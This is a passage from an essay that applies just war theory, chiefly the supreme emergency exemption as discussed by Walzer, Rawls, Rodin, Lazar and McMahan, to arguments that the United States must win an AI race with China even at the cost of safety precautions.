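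On a strict reading, Rawls requires a threat to decent societies in general. A single nation facing destruction while the rest of the world was safe might have to accept it rather than attack civilians. Rawls never states this conclusion, which depends on what he leaves out. One of his remarks suggests that he also cared about how the victor would treat the particular people it defeated. He says that a democratic people might in some circumstances do better to accept defeat, if the terms were moderate, did not humiliate them and allowed for a decent political relationship. Hitler offered no such relationship to any of his enemies, whom he meant to rule by terror.

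That remark matters for AI even if the strict reading is wrong. A country that had lost an AI race would have to consider the winner's terms, and accepting some terms would be better than doing what might be needed to avoid them.

Rawls also considers American leaders' reasons for using the atomic bomb. Some historians think they wanted to impress the Russians and make them easier to deal with, as well as to shorten the war and save lives. He rejects this kind of reasoning because it "justifies too much, too easily", and because it helps a dominant power quiet its moral worries. Of these reasons, impressing the Russians is the closest to a concern for primacy, since it was about the American position in the coming rivalry.

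To meet Rawls's standard on the strict reading, an advocate of an AI race would have to show that a rival's lead endangered decent societies everywhere. A warning about American decline would not be enough, even if the decline ended in American subjection. Arguments that predict a decisive strategic advantage do describe a power that could reach every society, but the advocate would still have to explain why the state that held it would use it to bring on something like the dark age that Churchill feared.

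### No exemption at all

Coady thinks nobody should have the exemption. As Primoratz recounts, he begins by asking why only states should have it, since an insurgent group may also speak for a people in mortal danger. If insurgents can claim it, Coady asks, why not a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend, or a single person who truly has no other way out? He argues that the idea that it can be right to do wrong is only believable if such cases are extremely rare, and each new claimant makes them less rare. Primoratz accepts that stateless peoples should have the same claim as states, but he doesn't extend it further, because he thinks that the scale of the killing matters and that a people provides the framework for its members' whole lives.

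Walzer recognized that the individual is the hardest case. Anyone who thinks a nation may kill bystanders to save itself must either allow a person to do the same, perhaps by using a bystander as a human shield, or explain why a nation is different.

Another argument for an absolute ban is about responsibility. According to Primoratz in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Per Bauhn holds that people are responsible for what they do themselves but, except in special circumstances, not for what they fail to stop others from doing. On this view, if a government refuses to massacre civilians and its enemy then commits a massacre, only the enemy is to blame.

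The laws of war already contain the absolutists' rule. Bellamy notes that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 require humane treatment of people who take no part in the fighting "in all circumstances", with no exception for military necessity. Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions for ordinary restraint have broken down. He does not think Walzer meant to change the laws of war.

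Critics charge that absolutists ask leaders to sacrifice their own people. Sidney Axinn, whom Bellamy quotes, says that nobody wants leaders so concerned with their personal morality that they will not do what is necessary to win. Brian Orend calls absolutism irresponsible, because a government's foremost duty is to protect its citizens from massacre and enslavement, and unrealistic, because no real government would accept such limits on how it fights. Orend does not think the killing would be right, only that terror and duress might excuse it, as they might excuse the person who grabs the bystander. Primoratz finds this unconvincing, since political and military committees make such decisions after weighing the alternatives, and they would send out any member who was behaving like a terrified animal. The excuse is even weaker for an AI strategy that officials draw up over months or years.

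Bellamy mainly replies that leaders do not face the choice Axinn and Orend describe. The British government seemed to have no alternative to bombing cities in 1940 largely because the air force had prepared for little else. Its chief recommended attacks on densely populated industrial centres as early as 1918, and Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the service between the wars, insisted that its job was to defeat the enemy nation and not just the enemy army. Another officer, John Slessor, argued in lectures in the early 1930s that aircraft would be more useful against an army's supply lines and headquarters. Bellamy thinks ministers would have had more options if Slessor had won that argument.

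He also credits Britain's survival to the German air force's failure to win control of the skies rather than to the bombing. Despite the raids, German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level.

In a supreme emergency, Bellamy would still let a threatened people's pilots fly higher for their own safety, although their bombs would then kill more civilians. He might even allow small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. The targets must be military, and civilian deaths must not be the means of winning or out of proportion to the good achieved. He concedes he cannot prove that fewer civilians would die under his rules than under Walzer's.

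This answers the charge better for 1940 than it does in general. If another way of fighting is always available, Walzer's condition that there be no alternative is never met, and he and Bellamy disagree mainly about military history. The difficult case is when no alternatives remain, because an absolutist then has to say that the people should accept destruction. Walzer calls this a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall. Coady replies that most moral theories treat something as absolute, and that the ban on murder is at least as certain as any principle people would use to override it. He admits that it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

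### What an AI claim would have to show

Loss of primacy does not qualify on any of these views. Loss of independence qualifies only if it comes with mass violence or a much wider collapse, and for the absolutists not even then. These views can have harsh consequences. If China used an AI lead to annex Taiwan without killing or expelling its people, the Taiwanese would suffer a great injustice and be entitled to resist, but on Primoratz's view they would not face a moral disaster.

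An argument that might satisfy Primoratz would have to be much more specific than the usual warnings about dominance. Its author would need good evidence that a rival meant to exterminate or expel a people, that the proposed measure would prevent it, and that nothing else would. The last condition is especially hard to meet in an AI race, because agreements and defensive measures are possible alternatives. Bellamy's account of the air force is also relevant, because a government that spends years preparing only to win a race may find in a crisis that, partly through its own doing, it has nothing else to try.

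Skipping safety tests is not deliberate killing, however, so even an absolute ban on targeting civilians would not directly forbid it. The rule of proportionality would still apply, and it requires the expected good to outweigh the expected harm. Bellamy is lenient about unintended deaths only when a community's existence is at stake. If a country stands to lose only its lead, the good of keeping it is fairly modest, and a serious chance of losing control of superintelligence would far outweigh it.

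## The view that losing self-government is enough

Primoratz calls a state's loss of independence a political disaster at most. Many people would find that far too mild, and would say that a people under foreign rule has lost what it most needed to protect, even if the foreigners never kill anyone. Much of the best material for this view comes from Walzer, although he never quite commits to it.

### A state of one's own

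In his 1980 reply to his critics, Walzer imagines a country called Algeria where revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but create a brutal religious dictatorship that puts women back under men's authority. The regime has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if put into Algeria's water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. The Algerians would forget their old political and religious culture without any sense of loss, and would build a regime that respected civil liberties and treated women as equals. Walzer assumes that his readers much prefer the Swedish system, but he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because Algeria's religion and politics have a value for Algerians that a foreigner's preferences cannot override.

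The chemical kills no one, so the only wrong left in the example is that outsiders decide how a people will live. Walzer also discusses a real case, Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won the next one in 1979. Between the two campaigns, they negotiated a broader coalition and had to commit themselves to a fairly definite kind of government. The philosopher David Luban thought that foreigners should have intervened to save the rebels in 1978. Walzer objects that this would have ended the bargaining early and left the intervening state and its favourite faction to decide what came next. He argues that every Nicaraguan had a right to live in "a civil society of a Nicaraguan sort", and that even a well-meaning foreign army would have violated that right.

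Other rights depend on the right to self-government. Walzer argues that nobody can simply announce a list of rights and then look around for armed men to enforce it. People come to recognize rights through politics, which requires a political community. "As individuals need a home," he writes, "so rights require a location." A conquered people might keep its freedom of speech and worship, but only for as long as the conqueror allowed. Walzer also warns against merging the world's states into one political arena, because if it became brutal, people would have nowhere to flee and no example of anything better. This warning applies at least as well to a single state with a decisive strategic advantage, although Walzer was not thinking of conquest.

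The case for this view is serious. Even without a massacre, subjugation wrongs every member of a community, leaves their other rights at the mercy of a foreign power, and could be very hard to escape if the conqueror has no rivals left.

But in the same article, Walzer says that breaking into a political community takes something valuable from its members unless it rescues them from massacre, enslavement or expulsion. He seems to consider those three things worse than losing self-government.

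The article also deals mostly with what invaders may not do, and very little with what their victims may do to other people to stay independent. A right to fight invading soldiers for independence need not include a right to sacrifice innocent people for it.

### "Better dead than Red"

Walzer comes closest to giving independence more weight than that in his chapter on nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to answer a nuclear attack by destroying the other's cities, and so threatened to kill millions of innocent people. Walzer considers the threat immoral because thousands of trained people stand ready to carry it out. The threat's defenders said it protected their country from nuclear destruction and from foreign domination through atomic blackmail. The two dangers were linked, because a country willing to accept domination could avoid destruction by surrendering.

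Walzer reluctantly accepts this defence. His argument for the early bombing of German cities depended on the evil of Nazism. He says the argument for deterrence doesn't depend on a similar judgement about Stalinism, although he finds it highly plausible that Stalinism was a great evil. It requires only the premise that surrender would deprive a country of values central to its existence as an independent state. He finds it intolerable that advances in technology should leave any nation at the mercy of a great power willing to extend its authority by threats. An advocate of an AI race could make almost the same argument.

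An advocate who borrows Walzer's argument about nuclear weapons would also have to accept its condition that the weaker side's disadvantage be absolute. An army that keeps to the rules of war while its enemy breaks them may be at a disadvantage, but only a partial one that it can make up for in other ways. A country without nuclear weapons cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use them, which is why Walzer says that supreme emergency has become "a permanent condition". By the same standard, a gap in AI would count only if the weaker side had no other way to protect itself. A lag of a few months is far from that, unless someone can show how the disadvantage would become absolute.

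This chapter is the best evidence that Walzer thinks independence can justify setting aside an ordinary moral rule, but he only lets a country threaten something monstrous, in the hope that it will never have to harm anyone. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Walzer replies that the babies would probably suffer for life, while the people deterrence holds hostage live normally and hardly notice. If deterrence had required governments to kill millions every so often, nobody would have accepted it for long. He thinks retaliating after deterrence had failed would be purely destructive.

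Building AI to match a rival's, so that the rival cannot dictate terms, looks rather like building a deterrent. Cutting safety precautions to build it faster is harder to defend as deterrence, because it endangers bystanders even if the rival never attacks. The contrast isn't perfect, since nuclear arsenals also carried a risk of accidental war.

Walzer doubts that anyone really thought a nuclear holocaust preferable to the expansion of Soviet power, but people did argue about the choice. In February 1958 *Time* reported that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to bring Communist domination, and preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. *Christianity Today* quoted the report with dismay. *Civil Defense*, an article that disputed the choice, reports that George Kennan, the diplomat behind the American policy of containing Soviet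 power, told the *New York Times Magazine* that it was better to be Red than dead.

Russell had sounded different in October 1945, when he wrote that he would prefer an atomic war to universal domination by a government with the evil characteristics of the Nazis. The two positions may be consistent. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and he was imagining the worst possible ruler. By 1958 a war could have destroyed both sides. Someone who thinks this way has no fixed view of how much to sacrifice for self-government, and would need to know who the new ruler would be and how much harm resistance would do.

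The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) opposed surrender. He warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead", and he doubted that a conquered people could count on freeing itself later. Resistance movements under Hitler could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him. Hook argued that a Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its entire resistance movement or face immediate destruction. People who had urged disarmament to avoid destruction would then have the same reason to urge obedience.

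No historical case is a proper test of this argument. The peoples of Eastern Europe recovered their self-government in 1989, after four decades of Soviet domination, but the Soviet Union never had a nuclear monopoly and much of the world remained outside its control. Hook's point about the missing refuge is probably the best reason to think that subjugation by AI could be worse than past subjugation, but it depends on a lead far larger than any the Soviet Union ever had.

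Hook also thought it absurd to treat nuclear war and surrender as the only options, because the balance of terror was already a third option. Another contributor to the same magazine issue, writing in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), rejected both slogans and wanted to contain Communism while gaining time. They were right that the choice was avoidable. Claims that a country must either win the AI race or submit deserve the same suspicion.

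### The bloodless invasion

Suppose, though, that an invader really is coming and the victims can stay independent only by killing enemy soldiers. Most people think the victims may obviously do so, but a collection of essays edited by the philosophers Cécile Fabre and Seth Lazar shows how hard it is to explain why.

In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, Rodin distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Genocidal aggression, which he defines broadly, threatens large numbers of people with death, serious injury, slavery or lasting expulsion from their homes. Political aggression aims at land, resources or a friendlier government. A political aggressor is ready to kill, but only people who resist, like a highwayman who demands "your money or your life". If nobody resists, nobody dies, so it seems to be the victims, not the invader, who choose bloodshed if they fight.

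One answer is that an independent community is valuable enough to kill for. Rodin tests this with the chocolate company Cadbury. A Quaker founded it in 1824, and it built its workers a model village and kept its own values and loyalties for nearly two centuries. In 2010 the American food company Kraft bought it in a hostile takeover. Cadbury's chairman, chief executive and finance chief left within a day, and Kraft later closed a historic factory, cutting 400 jobs. Nobody thought Cadbury's independence was worth a single life. Rodin adds that the answer would be the same if the takeover had been fraudulent, or if the company had been owned and democratically run by its employees. He sees no reason why self-determination should justify killing for a state if it doesn't for a company.

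The comparison leaves out Walzer's point about location. Cadbury's workers kept the same courts, police and vote after the takeover, and they could resign. A conqueror takes control of the institutions that protect people from a bad ruler. Rodin partly agrees, since he counts an attack that leaves people with no effective state as genocidal aggression. He disagrees only about whether the state has to be their own.

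Another answer is that the invader's threat to kill resisters is itself a threat to life, so the victims may kill in return. John Locke argued this about robbers, and Rodin lists Fabre among its modern defenders. Rodin replies, borrowing an argument from Lazar, that this is circular. The invader will kill only if the victims resist, so the threat to kill cannot be what justifies resisting. He thinks the threat counts against fighting, because the people who die will often be the defenders' own families and neighbours. He imagines an armed man who occupies a house, eats the family's food and makes them do all the work. If fighting him would probably get a child killed, most parents would put up with him until he threatened to kill someone even if they didn't resist.

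Rodin concludes that the right of national self-defence is a myth when the threat is only political. Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, puts the same reasoning into numbered premises. In simplified form, they run:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the principles of ordinary life would permit it.
2. Those principles permit killing blameless people only to protect vital interests, such as life and bodily integrity.
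3. Nobody can repel an invasion without killing many blameless people.
4. Some invaders threaten only political interests.
5. Political interests are not vital.

It follows that nobody may fight such an invader. Lazar finds this hard to believe and takes it as a reason to reject the first premise and look for principles that apply only to war. He grants that Rodin, who accepts the conclusion, is consistent.

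Some philosophers attack the fourth premise by saying that no real invasion has been bloodless. Lazar thinks a sound theory should cover bloodless invasions anyway, and that they aren't so unlikely. Leaked British rules from Iraq in 2006 allowed lethal force only to save lives or to protect equipment whose loss could endanger lives. An army could obey such rules throughout a political conquest if nobody fought back. A state with an overwhelming AI lead might come even closer to a bloodless invasion, because resistance would look hopeless from the start.

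The fifth premise is more doubtful. Lazar defends it with the example of a woman who, through no fault of her own, blocks a man's way to the polling station at every election. Lazar holds that the man is not permitted to harm her to get his vote back. That seems right, but the man still lives in a democracy where other people's votes restrain the government. When a whole people loses its vote, nobody is left to restrain the government. Each person therefore loses more than one vote, though this loss may still be smaller than the loss of a life.

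### When soldiers may die for independence

McMahan, in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, takes a middle position. He agrees that states are too quick to assume they may fight what he calls lesser aggression, but he thinks doing so is sometimes permissible. His main example is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Argentina tried to take the islands from Britain. Only 1,800 people lived there. If nobody had resisted, the Argentines would have harmed no one physically, and Britain could have resettled and compensated the islanders. The war killed 650 Argentine combatants and wounded another 1,100. McMahan thinks those deaths may have been proportionate, but that 100,000 deaths would not have been.

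He starts from the idea that a person who helps to do wrong becomes liable to some harm, meaning that others can inflict that much without violating that person's rights. Most invading soldiers are young, acting under orders and misinformed about their cause, and each contributes only a little to the political loss, so each may be liable to less harm than death. Let *d* be the harm of being killed and *x* the most harm that a soldier is liable to. Killing him then involves an extra harm, *y* = *d* − *x*, which needs a separate justification. Killing *n* soldiers involves a total extra harm of *n* × *y*, which the defenders may inflict only if it is clearly the lesser evil.

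Suppose death counts as 100 units of harm and each soldier is liable to 70. Each killing then leaves 30 units to justify, so killing 650 soldiers leaves 19,500 and killing 100,000 leaves three million. The islanders would lose the same thing in either case, so at some point the deaths outweigh their loss. A larger invading army can also weaken the defenders' argument, because each soldier contributes less to the harm and so is liable to less.

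Several considerations can help justify fighting. The victims may greatly outnumber the soldiers they would have to kill. The invaders' readiness to kill also increases their liability, as McMahan explains with an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A woman may not shoot a thief in the leg to recover a purse containing ten dollars, but perhaps she may if the thief is a mugger holding a gun on her. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because the mugger has already wronged her by putting her in danger before she does anything.

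Deterrence also matters, and Rodin seems too dismissive in giving it almost no weight because its benefits are distant and uncertain. Lazar points out that if everyone accepted that a people may not fight a political aggressor, expansionist governments would have good reason to attempt such aggression more often. McMahan agrees, though he denies that deterrence requires a war every time. He also counts the risk that an invader who wants little at first will later want more.

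McMahan's reasons mostly concern what accompanies the loss of self-government, but other philosophers argue that the loss itself is graver than he and Rodin allow. Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that subjugation builds disrespect into a people's institutions, and that this permits much greater force in response than exclusion from politics would on its own. *Self-Defense, Proportionality, and Defensive War against Mitigated Aggression* appeals to what Philip Pettit calls "anti-power", roughly people's security against someone else's arbitrary control. This helps with the case of a kind conqueror, whose subjects may live comfortably but only as long as he stays kind.

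This view is probably the best explanation of why people resent even mild foreign rule, and it fits Walzer's Algerian example well. It also makes ordinary defensive war much easier to accept. In *Against the Odds*, Lang finds no barrier in principle to Ukraine's resistance to Russia, though he says that civilian and military casualties must still count. Russia's invasion involved bloodshed from the start, so the Ukrainians don't need to rest their case on independence alone.

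### From soldiers to bystanders

A bystander has done nothing to take anyone's independence. The reasons that make it permissible to kill an invader, such as his part in the wrongdoing and his readiness to kill, do not apply to her. If killing soldiers for independence alone is already this hard to justify, harming bystanders for it requires a much stronger case.

Lazar thinks ordinary morality never allows people to kill a blameless bystander for a political interest, even as a side effect. He considers the idea, citing Fabre and Helen Frowe, that people may give their own interests extra weight when they defend themselves, but he doubts that this could justify killing a bystander over anything less than a vital interest. Rodin makes a similar point about loyalty, arguing that a father may not deliberately kill a stranger's child to save his own two children. On this reasoning, the special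 care that governments owe their own citizens does not entitle them to kill foreigners deliberately.

McMahan would allow some unintended deaths in a war for independence, but he says the victims must capitulate if the harm to bystanders is disproportionate even after counting the value of deterrence. He applies this even when the aggressor would do the killing. Suppose Saddam Hussein had credibly threatened in 1991 to destroy every Israeli city if anyone opposed his invasion of Kuwait. On this view, driving him out would have been wrong, and Kuwait would have remained under his rule.

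McMahan also points to a double standard. Many stateless peoples want a state, but most governments tell them that they may not fight for one if doing so would harm others too much. He thinks the same limit should apply to peoples who already have a state and want to keep it. He adds that Poland survived partition, the murder of its intellectuals and decades of rule by Moscow's proxies.

Foreign rule can be bad enough to change the answer. McMahan does not count an indefinite occupation with martial law, curfews and tight limits on emigration as lesser aggression, and Rodin treats slavery and torture as threats to vital interests. Locke argues that a robber who uses force to get me into his power gives me no reason to suppose that he won't then take everything else. McMahan accepts that a large foreign garrison may justify assuming the worst, though he thinks Argentina's generals would have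 been insane to mistreat the islanders. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have something like a garrison everywhere. That is a good reason to fear subjugation, but because of what might follow it rather than the loss of self-government itself.

A real threat to self-government could probably justify some of the added risk to bystanders from dropping AI precautions, but hardly a substantial chance of killing people all over the world, most of whom would gain nothing from one country's independence.

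### The survival of a state and of a people

Governments and courts often set the threshold in terms of states rather than peoples. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war. But it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. Rodin takes this as a sign that the court gave almost limitless value to the state. The British government has cited the opinion as a positive legal basis for its nuclear deterrent. Both readings rely heavily on the court's failure to reach a conclusion, and Rodin notes that the court may simply have found no law that settled the matter.

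The phrase also leaves open whether the state or its people's self-government has to survive. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990 without its people losing self-government, because they had voted freely for parties that wanted unification. A satellite state continues to exist even though its people have lost self-government.

Walzer sees a government as only its citizens' instrument, which offers a way to sort such cases. On his view, citizens owe a tyrant nothing and may overthrow him. If a clear majority of them welcomed an invader, he thinks it would be odd to accuse the invader of any crime. Somoza's fall in 1979 ended a regime and, on Walzer's account, was an exercise of Nicaraguan self-government.

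So if a rival's AI lead discredited a ruling party and the country's own citizens removed it from power, no supreme emergency would have occurred, however desperate its leaders thought the situation was. This applies to the United States and China alike. Undemocratic countries also have something to lose. Walzer argues that foreigners should presume that a government fits its people unless the lack of fit is radically apparent, and many Chinese citizens who dislike their government would dislike an American one more.

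Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack put the very existence of the state in danger. The version Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 drops this survival requirement. It requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it extends the same protection to Belarus. This threshold is much lower than the one in Walzer's 1988 lecture, which expressly excludes threats to a community's present territory. The new threshold also depends on what Russia counts as its territory, which since 2022 has included four regions of Ukraine that it claims to have annexed. Both versions concern conventional attacks, so a rival's AI lead would meet neither threshold unless the rival used it to attack.

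## The view that losing the AI race means losing independence

Nobody loses self-government merely because a rival has better AI. Anyone who warns that losing the race would cost America its independence must have in mind a chain of events that begins with better software in Chinese data centres and ends with a foreign government dictating American policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described much of that chain in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, which has reportedly been influential in Washington. Set out in steps, the argument is:

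1. A lead in AI compounds, because AI speeds up AI research. (Empirical)
2. A compounding lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. (Empirical)
3. The state that holds this advantage would use it to subordinate its rivals. (Empirical, but a forecast of what people would choose to do)
4. Subordination ends a people's self-government. (Partly empirical, partly a matter of definition)
5. The country that comes second therefore loses its independence and not just its rank. (Follows from 1 to 4)
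6. Losing independence is bad enough to excuse measures that would otherwise be wrong. (Moral)

An emergency claim needs the sixth step as well as the fifth, where advocates often stop, because a country can suffer a terrible loss and still not be permitted to wrong other people.

### From a lead to foreign rule

Aschenbrenner puts most of his effort into the technical and military claims. He imagines billions of automated scientists completing decades of weapons research in a few years. He thinks that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about this, and the rest of the argument depends on it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that there is no such thing as a "GDP race", because a race needs a finish line. They add that if AI gives nobody a decisive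 advantage, the countries behind cannot be dominated, at least if they act together, and may eventually catch up. In that case, coming second would mean decline rather than a loss of independence.

The forecast that the winner would subordinate everyone else usually gets less attention than the claim that it could. A state may be able to dominate its rivals without wanting to. Aschenbrenner's favourite example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew him. It had overwhelming superiority both times, so superiority cannot explain why it removed him only in the second war, by which time American leaders' aims had changed.

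Subordination also comes in degrees. A winner might forbid its rivals to build superintelligence and otherwise leave them alone. That would somewhat resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons while five keep theirs. Japan and Brazil joined and still govern themselves, though they joined voluntarily and the loser of an AI race might have no choice. A winner that picked its rivals' ministers or wrote their laws would clearly have ended their self-government. Advocates rarely say which of these outcomes they expect.

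Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing is in a nation's interest from the claim that racing is morally right. They say that, on an impartial view of morality, racing is right only if the nation's victory would be much better for the world. An exemption is a moral permission, so national interest can't justify it. For example, a government can't excuse putting Brazilians at risk by showing that the risk benefits Americans.

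How bad it is to come second also affects how much risk a country may run to avoid it. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing would cut a country's chance of coming second from 50 to 20 per cent but raise the chance of humanity losing control of AI by 10 percentage points. Let *L* be the harm of coming second and *C* the harm of losing control. Racing is then worth it only if

0.3 × *L* > 0.1 × *C*,

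which means that coming second would have to be more than a third as bad as losing control. If losing control would kill everyone, a fall in rank is nowhere near that bad, and it is hard to believe that foreign rule over one country is either. A government that counted only its own citizens might reach a different answer if it expected the rival to exterminate them, since they would die either way. But it would have to expect extermination, and the argument in six steps predicts only subordination.

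Aschenbrenner would dispute the 10 points. He thinks a comfortable American lead of perhaps two years would make AI safer, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. With a lead of two months, he expects it to race "no holds barred". If he is right, a long lead lowers both risks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American government would use its lead to slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

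### From dominance to survival

Few American advocates set out all six steps. They often talk only about winning, which makes it hard to tell what they think the loser would lose.

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on Truth Social. Leavy (2026) thought his instincts were correct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vice President JD Vance was gloomier in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, wondering whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved" to AI mediated by China if the United States paused and China did not.

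Companies and researchers have made similar claims. In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published two scenarios for the US and China in 2028 and argued that democracies must lead. That November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were partly warning against this way of thinking, fearing that officials would come to see falling behind as worse than a serious risk of losing control of AI.

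| Statement | Loss at stake | How the loss would come about |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's recommendation, 2024 | None | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | American "preeminence" and the free world's survival | An intelligence explosion brings military dominance, which a dictatorship might use for world conquest |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | First rank and the power to set standards | The country with the largest AI industry sets global standards and gains economic and military benefits |
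| Vance, 2025 | Enslavement, in some sense | China keeps building AI while America pauses |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Both defeat by an adversary and "lagging behind a rival" | Fear of either leads officials to gamble with everyone's lives |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The power to shape "the rules and norms" for AI | China catches up with the help of American computing power |
| Trump, September 2026 | First rank | None |
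| Amodei, November 2026 | Being first to build AI, which would go to authoritarian states | None in that passage |

Most of these statements concern primacy or hegemony. Shaping the world's rules and norms for AI is hegemony almost by definition, but many peoples govern themselves under international rules that stronger states wrote. Vance is the only speaker here who uses Walzer's word, and he probably did not mean slavery in the dictionary sense that Walzer insisted on. Being "enslaved" to an AI system sounds more like depending on foreign technology that one cannot refuse.

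Treasury Secretary Bessent has described the stakes of the AI race differently within a few months. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, he called the United States an AI superpower, said China was "trailing substantially" and wanted to keep the lead. A finance minister might talk this way about any important industry, and a listener would not guess that national survival depended on the race. In September he said that nothing else would matter if China won.

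Aschenbrenner also shifts from survival to preeminence in his opening lines. He writes that the free world's "very survival will be at stake", and in the next sentence he asks whether "we" can maintain "our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". He links the two by saying that Americans owe their peace and freedom to their economic and military preeminence, but he states this in one sentence and does not defend it. Later, when he explains why he expects arms control to fail, he again describes the same race in terms of predominance instead of survival, writing that both governments will realize that "international economic and military predominance is at stake".

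He does argue that survival is at stake. He describes drone swarms that could kill a country's leaders and their families, biological weapons that could target particular ethnic groups, and a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow because its robot soldiers would always obey. These are real mechanisms for the worst losses. But he says much less about why China would do such things to Americans than about what a state with superintelligence could do.

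*Superintelligence Strategy* shows how easily losing primacy can be equated with losing independence. As quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They predict that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if "lagging behind a rival" seemed unacceptable. The slogan was about Communist rule, whereas a country can lag behind a rival for decades without being ruled by it. The three writers describe this reasoning without endorsing it, but they don't mention the difference between the two losses.

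Amodei's argument is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough power to deter aggression. But he finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination, when war also depends heavily on factories, energy, engineers and alliances.

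Amodei uses the danger of authoritarian AI to reject a complete stop, but in the same essays he calls for a slower pace, new safety laws and coordination with China. He is therefore not really asking for an emergency exemption. A leader who believed his country faced enslavement or extermination would hardly propose slowing down. Amodei evidently thinks the American lead is large enough to leave some room for caution.

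The US government has not behaved as if it faced an emergency either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. In September 2026 the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is sensible whatever one thinks of China, but the chip sales are hard to reconcile with the belief that nothing else would matter if China won. Officials may disagree with one another, or some may speak more strongly than they believe.

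### If China made the same argument

None of the six steps refers to a particular country. If they are applied neutrally, as Waldron considers doing with the idea of supreme emergency, they favour the country in second place, which by Bessent's account is China. China could cut its own safety testing or sabotage American data centres and say its independence was at stake.

Walzer's 1980 reply to his critics warns against reserving the exemption for countries that deserve it, as some advocates might want to do. He was defending the rule that when one foreign power intervenes on one side of a civil war, other powers may intervene on the other, whatever the moral character of either side. His critics disliked the rule's neutrality. He answered that all the rules of war are neutral in this way, and that without neutrality there would be no rules, only "permissions addressed to the Forces of Good"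 to do whatever they needed to win.

Walzer also considered a "sliding scale" for the rules of war. As *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust* recounts, the more just a country's cause, the more rights it would have and the fewer its enemies would have. He rejected this in favour of the supreme emergency exemption, which overrides the rules only when catastrophe is imminent. Limiting the exemption to countries with a just cause would partly restore the sliding scale.

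Treating the laws of war as a kind of contract gives another reason for neutrality. In *Contractarianism and Emergency*, Benbaji interprets these laws, including the emergency exemption, as terms of an actual agreement between states. It is hard to see why China would agree to a term that let only the United States break the rules. Rawls is only partly neutral, since he limits the exemption to well-ordered societies, and an American who doubts that China respects basic human rights could say that China does not qualify. But this limit only determines who may claim an emergency, and does not help show that a Chinese lead would be one.

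Chinese leaders do not seem to have made the same argument in public about losing to the United States. The closest example may be the Chinese academic's "knockout game" warning that Zhou reported, but it did not suggest that Americans would take away China's self-government. Rendall and colleagues support their view that China is not yet racing by quoting the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

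Beijing's silence may mean that its leaders don't believe AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, or that they believe it but see no benefit in saying so. If they don't believe it, American speeches about the race could help persuade them. This is one reason Rendall and colleagues want to avoid provoking a race that has not clearly begun.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show where the argument would lead if both governments accepted it. They set out the choice as they think advocates see it, as a prisoner's dilemma, with scores that show only which outcomes are better:

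| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 for each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 for each |

The United States and China each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. If each government also thinks that scoring 0, by holding back while the other races, means losing its independence, neither will dare to hold back first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing is dangerous even for the winner and because each side's choice affects what the other does. A government that announces an emergency may help cause the behaviour it fears.

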